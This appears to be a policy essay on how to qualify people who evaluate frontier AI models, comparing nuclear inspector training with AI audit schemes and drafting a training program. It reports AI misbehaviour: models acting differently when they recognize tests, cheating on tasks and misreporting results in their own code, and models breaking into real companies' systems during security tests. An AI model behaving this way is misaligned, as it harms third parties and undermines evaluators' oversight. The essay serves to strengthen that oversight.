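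- a PhD, recognized peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Any one of these is enough, and because they are only "indicative", a company could accept something else. All three concern a person's past. The NRC also gives credit for experience, but it still requires most trainees to show what they can do.

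An invented example shows what these qualifications can miss. Two evaluators each have a PhD and three years' experience in computer security. Both test whether a model can break into a practice network. One gives the model a single attempt at each task, and it succeeds 10 percent of the time. The other gives it ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, the expected result is:

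share of tasks solved = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Both results are accurate, but the 10 percent figure understates the risk because a real attacker could try ten times. The Code requires evaluators to get at least as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could. The evaluators' résumés wouldn't have revealed the difference, but an experienced colleague watching the first evaluator set up the test would probably have noticed it.

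An evaluator can also do damage during a test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. A credential such as a doctorate in virology doesn't show whether an evaluator would take precautions like checking the network connection before a test.

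The Code makes up for some of this with rules about the work itself. Evaluations must be reproducible, and the team must have enough access, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. These rules matter because even an excellent evaluator would do poor work in two days, and because they give a later reviewer something to check, such as how many attempts the model had.

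#### Outside evaluators under the Code

Signatories must also have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, model-testing experience and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The Code doesn't set a minimum number of years of experience or require anyone to observe the evaluators at work. The developer appoints them and can rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff.

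Another exception applies when a developer looks early for qualified evaluators and still can't find any. It may then go ahead without them, but it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. One suitable way to look is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

This exception makes the definition of "qualified" more important. If the standard is too low, almost any consultant will qualify. If it is very high, few evaluators will meet it, and more developers can say that they found nobody. A public list of accredited evaluators would make that harder to say, provided those evaluators had time to take the work.

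### ISO/IEC 42006 and management audits

A company can already hire accredited auditors for AI, but they audit its management system, the policies and procedures through which it runs part of its work, rather than its models. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify these systems.

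ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025 and adds to a general standard for certification bodies. It has sections on conflicts of interest, technical competence, outside experts, personnel records and how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a certification firm is fit to operate. The firm is then responsible for having competent auditors. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of this certification market.

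This is useful for its purpose. An auditor could check that a developer has a procedure for testing models before release, that someone approved the results and that the records exist. But the auditor wouldn't need to know whether ten attempts were enough. Even if colleagues had watched the auditor work many times, they would have seen only skill at auditing management systems. The developer's procedure might be fully documented and still miss the danger.

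### US commitments, laws and bills

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the external assessment or what counts as independent.

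The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they could still fill that gap. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If the companies write the definition themselves, they will set the standard for the people who evaluate them.

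#### California

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" must be registered.

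A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The rule therefore seems not to cover someone who tests a model on a developer's behalf for other reasons. CIO Dive reports that the registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An auditor could meet all of these without knowing how to test a model.

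The registry will at least show who is allowed to do an audit, which the NRC's own regions sometimes had to find out by phone. The deadline is far off for a field that changes this quickly.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require the largest AI developers to hire a federally licensed verification organization, which would report on them at least every six months. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

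To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its methods, how it would keep them current, and the technical qualifications of the people doing the assessments. The Commerce Department would decide whether the plan was adequate. The bill leaves any definition of those qualifications to later regulations.

The department would have to revoke a license if new technology had made the organization's methods obsolete. It would also have to do so if a model the organization had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the organization had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The department would therefore judge verifiers partly by results, which are better evidence than a plan. But catastrophes are rare, so a poor verifier could keep its license for years because nothing had gone wrong.

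Verifiers could hire specialists for part of the work but would remain responsible for all of it. This would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the NRC's use of outside experts.

The bill also requires a simpler annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or hiring people with expertise in frontier-model safety. The report must list everyone who took part, and the lead auditor must sign it. If the US ever creates a qualification for individuals, someone could use those lists to check whether the people who did the work held it, as a manager could have done in Region II.

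### Proposals for accreditation

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties. This resembles the NRC's system, which has limited and full qualification and separate technical journals. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote outside auditing of frontier models (Fortune, 2026). Several of his co-authors work for organizations that such a program might accredit.

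They also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer.

Under their proposal, auditors would test models and also examine information security, internal use of AI and how a company makes safety decisions. One person is unlikely to be expert in all of that, so the proposal lets organizations form consortia or hire subcontractors. Desai similarly argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different strengths, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

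The table compares these schemes and proposals.

| Scheme | Status | What it judges | Evidence of competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | In use; voluntary | The evaluation team and how it works | Degrees, publications, methods designed or experience |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | In use | The firm that certifies management systems | Auditors' knowledge and experience |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | The developer's controls | Not defined |
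| California laws | Signed; registry due by 2029 | Verification organizations and auditors | Designation criteria; registration |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The verification organization | An approved plan, including staff qualifications, and later results |
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Auditors | Tiered certification and specialty endorsements |

None of the evidence in the last column comes from watching a particular person test a model. The NRC gets much of its best evidence by watching individuals work, in its examiners' first operating test and in the tasks on the competency-based route.

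### The dispute over credentials

Supporters of a common standard want evaluations that readers can trust and compare. Desai argues that two developers could currently meet the accord's commitment with assessments of very different rigor. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' work. The case is strong because most people who rely on an evaluation can't repeat it. A customer who reads that a model solved 10 percent of the hacking tasks can't tell whether a sound evaluation would have found 65 percent.

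The differences between the NRC's regions show the limits of a shared qualification. A credential can rule out people who don't know the basics, but those who hold it also need clear criteria and regular comparison of their judgments to agree on borderline cases.

#### Barriers to entry

A demanding credential could shut out good evaluators. Small research groups have less money than large audit firms for applications, insurance and compliance staff, even if they know more about testing models. Desai acknowledges that smaller developers may likewise be unable to afford an expensive assessment. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills partly because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing.

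Demand for audits makes the problem worse. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If the number of audits grows faster than the number of people accredited to do them, developers will wait, rush the work or look for an exception like the one in the EU Code.

Supporters can reply that a credential doesn't have to be all or nothing. The tiers that Brundage and colleagues propose could give evaluators an equivalent of Basic Inspector Certification, so that a small group with deep knowledge of biological risks could join a larger team without qualifying in everything. This answers much of the objection, but someone still has to pay for the supervision.

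#### Frozen methods

Once a credential depends on a particular method, people have a reason to keep using that method. A developer's lawyers may prefer a test that the licensing office accepted last year to a better one it hasn't seen. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them.

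The usual response to outdated methods is to make approval temporary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its license if its methods became obsolete. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Desai points to a new commercial service that retests AI agents every quarter. These measures depend on somebody noticing that a method has stopped working. The people most likely to notice are the evaluators who use it and the developers whose models pass it, and both may have reasons not to report it.

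#### Credentials that certify little

The most serious doubt about certifying evaluators is whether the field has enough settled knowledge to base a certificate on. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. There is also little agreement about the main risks and how they might arise. Without settled knowledge, a certificate might show only that its holder follows current practice. It could also do harm if a developer used a certified evaluator's weak report to reassure customers.

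A companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. That is evidence against narrow audits, but it doesn't show whether the auditors were competent or whether a credential would have helped.

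Supporters of a credential could reply that some mistakes are already clear. Experts who disagree about how to measure a model's danger can still agree that an evaluator should record the settings, give the model a fair number of attempts and check that it can't reach the internet. A modest credential could cover only those practices, and its issuer could say so plainly. It would be better evidence of competence if candidates had to test a model while someone watched.

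Neither side has much direct evidence, because hardly any frontier-model evaluators are accredited and can be compared with the rest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of the quality of audits and auditors, and publish the results. One such study could give the same model to a dozen evaluators with different backgrounds and compare their reports. If the evaluators with doctorates and three years' experience did no better than the others, the EU Code's list would need rethinking.

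## Which parts of the program need a mature technology

The NRC can assume that most of what trainees learn about reactors will still be true when they start inspecting alone. That would be a poor assumption for people who test frontier AI models. But only some parts of the NRC's program depend on that assumption, so an organization borrowing from the program should consider each part separately.

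### What each feature assumes

| Feature | What it assumes | Does frontier-model evaluation meet the assumption? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged authority | Supervisors know which tasks a beginner can do safely | Mostly |
| Qualification journals | The work changes slowly enough to write down | For conduct and method, but not for technical details |
| Sign-offs | A qualified person has done the task recently | Rarely, because few people have and nobody certifies them |
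| Reactor-type courses and simulators | A few designs stay in use for decades | No, but evaluators can practice on real models |
| Qualification board | Members agree on what a good answer is | More on conduct than on how dangerous a result is |
| Refresher cycles | Most knowledge lasts at least three years | Not for technical knowledge |
| Classifications (the NRC's specialties) | The specialties stay much the same | For hazards such as biology, less for model behavior |
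| 24-month qualification period | Early lessons still apply at the end | Not for technical lessons |

Staged authority is the easiest feature to transfer. A new evaluator can rerun an existing test under supervision before designing one alone, even if the test changed last month. The supervisor mainly needs to know which tasks are risky. Rerunning a chemistry quiz is fairly safe, but a model given hacking tools can do a lot of harm if the test environment turns out to be connected to the internet.

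Reactor courses and simulators depend most on a mature technology, because they take years to develop and are useful only if the plants stay much the same. Evaluators may not need an equivalent, because trainees can practice on an older model in a sealed environment, which can be reset after a mistake.

Evaluators' specialties would last longer if they were based on hazards instead of models. The steps needed to grow a dangerous virus change much more slowly than models do, so a biologist's knowledge should stay useful through many model releases. But evaluators also test for problems that no established profession covers, such as a model sabotaging safety research.

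### The conditions that reactors provide

US power reactors come in two main types, and most of the 94 in operation started up in the 1970s and 1980s, so an inspector can use knowledge of one type for a whole career. AI companies replace their models much faster. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, on September 1. It released the next version on November 9 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that pace, Anthropic would release about ten versions in the two years that the NRC gives inspectors to learn a new reactor type.

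A new version of a model is only partly a new design. Much of what an evaluator knows about one version will apply to the next, but nobody knows in advance which parts won't.

#### Written limits and agreed grades

A reactor's technical specifications give inspectors written limits, many of them numerical. For example, the steam generator tube that cracked in the NRC's training scenario had to withstand three times the normal pressure difference, a requirement engineers can test.

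AI companies also write limits, but theirs are harder to apply than a numerical pressure limit. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for a model that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next version also fell short, but wanted to know what test result would have shown that it crossed the threshold.

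Even a numerical threshold may leave room for disagreement. Another Anthropic threshold is met when AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing some of the research. In early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR report that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on that report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because the threshold is in the middle of that range, two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether Anthropic has met it.

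NRC inspectors also disagree, especially about minor problems, but they have a shared color scale and written screening questions. Evaluators could build something similar by agreeing on how to grade a set of example results, without first settling every dispute about AI risk.

#### Records of past problems

Reactor inspectors can study decades of accidents, equipment failures and past findings. AI has a much shorter record, and much of it comes from the companies that develop the models. But evaluators could quickly build a good collection of cases to train on, because a computer can save every step of a test.

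Britain's AI Security Institute has produced material that could help train evaluators. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but the researchers read a sample of those and found that every one was a false alarm. A trainee could read the same transcripts, decide which showed sabotage and compare their answers with the researchers'. NRC trainees rarely get such a complete record of what happened.

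#### Access and people

NRC inspectors have a legal right to enter a plant and examine its records, whereas AI evaluators usually depend on what the developer agrees to show them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

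This lets readers know something is missing, but they can't check the reasoning, and trainees elsewhere can't learn from the case. Access can also differ within a single study. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Evaluators can negotiate better terms, but only a government can give them a legal right of access.

Qualified people are scarce too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organization may skip some model releases because its capacity is limited. If its staff can't test every important model, they will have little time to watch trainees.

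### How fast AI is changing

Forecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. One forecast was for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

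Other forecasters did better on the same benchmark. Epoch AI reports that one survey's median forecast for 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. But the same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. Someone planning a curriculum could therefore predict progress well in one subject and still misjudge it badly in another.

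METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its first results, from March 2025, showed this length doubling about every seven months. The pace has since increased, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If that pace held throughout a trainee's 24 months, models would be completing tasks 64 times as long by the end.

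The tests have had to change as well. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026), so it needed longer ones as models improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. Their November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so an evaluator who had learned only the original set would have needed retraining.

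#### Reasons to doubt the trend

These figures don't show that AI has become 64 times as capable at everything. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

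Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

Even if Ramez Naam is right that models are less capable in practice than the benchmark trend suggests, evaluators would need regular retraining. They would have to replace tests that had become too easy and learn why benchmark results differed from performance on real work.

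### Models that recognize a test

A pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is testing it. This is partly why the NRC can check a sample of equipment and draw conclusions about the rest. A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, so even a large sample of tests could be misleading.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model which kind it was reading. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model has an 80 percent chance of rating the test as more likely to be a test.

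The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, not whether they consider the question unprompted or change their behavior. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's users normally write.

Some models can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. In the British sabotage tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7 percent of cases when it answered without reasoning first, compared with 26.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus was slightly better at recognizing the tests when the researchers asked directly, so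 an evaluator who counted only the mentions would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

#### Making tests more realistic

Souly and colleagues tried to make their tests harder for models to recognize by copying the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, a programming assistant. They then gave models pairs of transcripts, one from the simulation and one from real use. On ordinary programming tasks, even the best model picked out the simulation only 62 percent of the time. The models recognized the sabotage scenarios more easily, perhaps because the task itself was unusual.

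#### A lesson that lasted four days

Knowledge about these models can go out of date very quickly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice tried a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line had barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. Four days earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

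This experiment shows how a careful evaluator could learn something true about current models and be wrong about the next one within a week. It was small and tentative and covered only one task, so we can't generalize from it about how Fable 5.2 behaves.

Evaluators also don't know how much a model's awareness of being tested affects their results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The report gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to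 issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

A qualified evaluator needs to know when to do that. Reactor inspectors rarely have to consider whether the equipment has invalidated their inspection.

### How quickly a qualification would age

A simple calculation shows how much the pace of change matters. Suppose 40 percent of a curriculum is technical, the rest stays current, and half of the technical part goes out of date every year. The share of the curriculum that is still current is:

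current share = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^(years ÷ half-life)

Here, the half-life is the time it takes for half of the technical material to go out of date. The table compares two illustrative half-lives: one year, which might suit a fast-moving field, and 20 years, which might suit reactors.

| Years since training | Half-life of 1 year | Half-life of 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | 70% | 97% |
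| 3 | 65% | 96% |
| 5 | 61% | 94% |

After two years, only a quarter of the technical material is still current. The overall figure is 70 percent, which may sound acceptable, but most of that is material that never changes. An evaluator in that position might write the report well but use a test that no longer works.

In a 24-month program, technical material can go out of date before the trainee qualifies. If trainees learn the material at a steady pace over two years and it has a half-life of one year, about 54 percent of it is still current when they finish. For a six-month program, the figure is about 85 percent. The NRC's order helps because the technical journal normally comes last, but a shorter program or a final technical update would help more.

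Refresher training would also have to be much more frequent. With a 20-year half-life, an inspector's technical knowledge is still 90 percent current after three years. With a one-year half-life, an evaluator's knowledge would fall to 90 percent in about eight weeks, which is less than the time between the last two Fable releases. Evaluators couldn't take a course that often, so they would have to learn about changes as part of their normal work.

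#### Is a one-year half-life realistic?

Benchmarks offer some indirect evidence. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks and called a benchmark "saturated" when it could no longer reliably separate the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. It puts the share at 42.9 percent for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent for those more than five years old.

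With a one-year half-life, about 97 percent of benchmarks would be saturated after five years. The actual figure was much lower, and the difference between the two age groups wasn't statistically significant, so the data don't support a one-year half-life for benchmarks in general. They may understate saturation, though, because people tend to stop using benchmarks that are no longer informative, and a study of widely used benchmarks would leave those out.

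The calculation also gives every lesson equal weight. An outdated detail about one benchmark may do little harm, but wrongly believing that models behave the same way during tests could undermine an entire evaluation.

### The argument that change makes qualification pointless

IMC 1245 limits the technical questions the NRC's oral board asks. The board is therefore a good counterexample to the argument that a formal qualification would soon certify knowledge evaluators no longer had, and that they shouldn't have one at all.

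The skills that the board checks should stay useful much longer than knowledge of a particular machine. Someone who admits uncertainty, questions convenient explanations and knows the limits of their authority will probably still have those habits after the technology changes. The NRC's training reflects this, since its first basic journal, in 2002, had an entry on objectivity and professional conduct, and the 2025 version still has one.

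Evaluators also seem likely to be needed for now. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is weak evidence about the next few years, since forecasters have often underestimated AI, but it suggests that someone still has to judge whether a test is worth running.

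#### Judgment without technical knowledge

A weakness of this defense of qualification is that the board can get by with few technical questions only because candidates have already passed their courses and journal entries. Good judgment may not be much use to someone who lacks that technical knowledge.

In the Fable 5.2 experiments, an automated grader marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations made the grader look faulty. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A cautious evaluator would have known to look again, but only someone who could read the code would have found the false claim.

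In the British tests, by contrast, the grader reported sabotage, and people who read the transcripts decided the grader was wrong. A general rule such as "trust the grader" or "trust the model's explanation" would have failed in one of the two cases. Evaluators need the habit of checking and enough current knowledge to understand what they find.

Qualification is still useful when the technology changes fast, but a single, long-lasting certificate is misleading. An evaluator could keep a qualification in conduct and method for several years, while permission to test a particular hazard or type of model expired much sooner. The NRC already partly separates the two, since an inspector who changes specialty has to learn the new subject but doesn't normally face a second board. If nobody enforces the shorter deadline, evaluators could end up like the agency's cybersecurity inspectors, who get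 little technical training after they qualify.

### Who qualifies the first assessors

Almost every check in the NRC's program requires someone who has already qualified. When the agency introduced its competency-based route in 2025, it could draw mentors from inspectors who had qualified under the older system, but AI evaluation has no older system to supply them.

The quickest solution is to appoint people with strong records, such as designers of widely used tests. They would probably be capable assessors, but, as with the EU Code's list of degrees and experience, nobody would have watched them work. They might also set the standard around their own methods. Many will have worked for AI companies or organizations that want accreditation, so they could have an interest in who else qualifies.

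Another option is to test the first assessors on models with known problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that researchers have already trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. An organization could give copies of such a model to 30 experienced evaluators without telling them what was wrong. Those who found the problem and explained it correctly would have shown their ability, and the organizers wouldn't need a qualified examiner to know the right answer.

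This would be hard to do with a reactor, because no licensee would damage a working plant to test an inspector. The method still has limits. Evaluators who know they are being assessed will search harder than usual, so some of the models should have no planted problem. A behavior researchers added deliberately may also be easier to find than one that developed by accident. And the exercise wouldn't show whether an evaluator can resist pressure from a developer.

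People from outside AI could help with that last part. An experienced NRC board chair could judge whether a candidate admits not knowing something or gives in too quickly to an objection. The chair might miss a technical mistake stated confidently, so each panel would also need someone who understood the model.

#### How one group's mistakes could spread

Suppose a program starts with 12 assessors who can each train two people a year. Training takes a year, and new graduates need another year of experience before they can train anyone. If nobody drops out or leaves, the program has 36 qualified people after one year, 60 after two and 132 after three.

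All 120 newcomers have learned from the original 12 or from people those 12 trained. If the first group shares a bad habit, such as giving models too few attempts at each task, most of the profession could soon have it too. Comparing assessors might not reveal the mistake, because they would all agree.

The first group should therefore come from several organizations that use different methods, and their status should be temporary. After a year or two, each member could evaluate a new set of models with known problems, prepared by people outside the program, and lose the right to assess others if they did badly.

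## A draft qualification program for frontier-model evaluators

Once an organization has its first assessors, it can build a program around them. The program described here is hypothetical, designed for an invented nonprofit whose ten evaluators mostly test new models for hacking ability before release. As on the NRC's competency-based route, mentors watch trainees do the work and write down what they see. The program lasts six months so that its technical lessons stay current.

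The draft covers what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. It leaves out whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has settled methods for measuring that. Two 2026 guides for outside evaluators set aside the related question of how a model is inclined to behave: OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Both cover ability testing in enough detail to base a task list on.

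### Six tasks to learn

The illustrative journal has one entry for each task.

| Task | What the trainee does while a mentor watches |
| --- | --- |
| Define the claim | Writes down, before any test runs, what the result could and couldn't show |
| Set up the environment | Checks every route out of it and confirms that the test can be solved |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Improves the prompts, tools and budget, then runs the final test on new items |
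| Judge whether a result is valid | Reads the records of the runs and decides which results to count |
| Report uncertainty | Gives a range and explains what could change it |
| Resist pressure | Responds to a developer who wants a finding changed |

#### Defining the claim

According to OpenAI's playbook, an evaluation usually tests one of three claims: that a model can do something at its best, that one model does better than another, or that a model's safeguards can withstand an attack. The claim determines the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it work through a task in steps. For a fair comparison, both models can use the same harness and budget. But that harness may suit one model badly, so the evaluator shouldn't present the scores as either model's best.

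The evaluator also has to decide what kind of user the test represents. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that some tests represent a typical user and others a skilled or malicious one. A skilled or malicious user may be able to cause harm with a model that is harmless in typical use.

#### Drawing out the model's full ability

The budget can change a result a great deal. OpenAI cites hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which models performed up to 59 percent better with 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) than with 10 million. They were still improving at 100 million. An evaluator who reported the result at 10 million as the model's limit would have underestimated what the model could do.

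Evaluators try many prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, and some will work only because they suit the particular test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets. With 100 items, an evaluator might use 4 to explore how the model behaves, 72 to improve the setup and 24 for the final result. The evaluator doesn't look at the last 24 until the setup is final.

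#### Judging and reporting the result

The trainee has to read records of successes as well as failures, because a high score can be as misleading as a low one. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. People then reviewed the successes and found that some relied on shortcuts that didn't show the intended ability. Without those successes, OpenAI reports, the estimate fell to about six hours.

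Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model solves 12 of the 24 final items, the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.10

The 95 percent range extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 30 to 70 percent. Even that may be too narrow, because it assumes the evaluator chose the right analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that one benchmark score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Trainees should report both the 95 percent range and the range of estimates across different analyses.

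#### Resisting pressure

Developers often have legitimate reasons to ask for changes to a report, such as protecting customer data. The evaluator has to accept those requests without letting the developer soften the conclusions.

METR's recent work shows some ways to do this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, that it had redacted nothing, and that its comments hadn't changed their conclusions. In the later assessment from which Anthropic removed much of the evidence, METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed the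 company's early-warning threshold.

The terms of access have since improved. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Anthropic gave up its veto when it granted six METR researchers employee-like access in October. Anthropic can still require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it. In the draft program, evaluators therefore log every change a developer requests and the outcome of each request.

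### Tests that reached the internet

The journal entry on test environments is based on a real failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyzes the four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but in fact they did.

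- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized the company was real.
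- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments the models used. Neither company knew about the connection at the time. Anthropic started searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It found three cases within a day, but the search missed some records, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August.

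Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had reasoned that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from its test one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the test, the model had clearly recognized such evidence only about 1 percent of the time.

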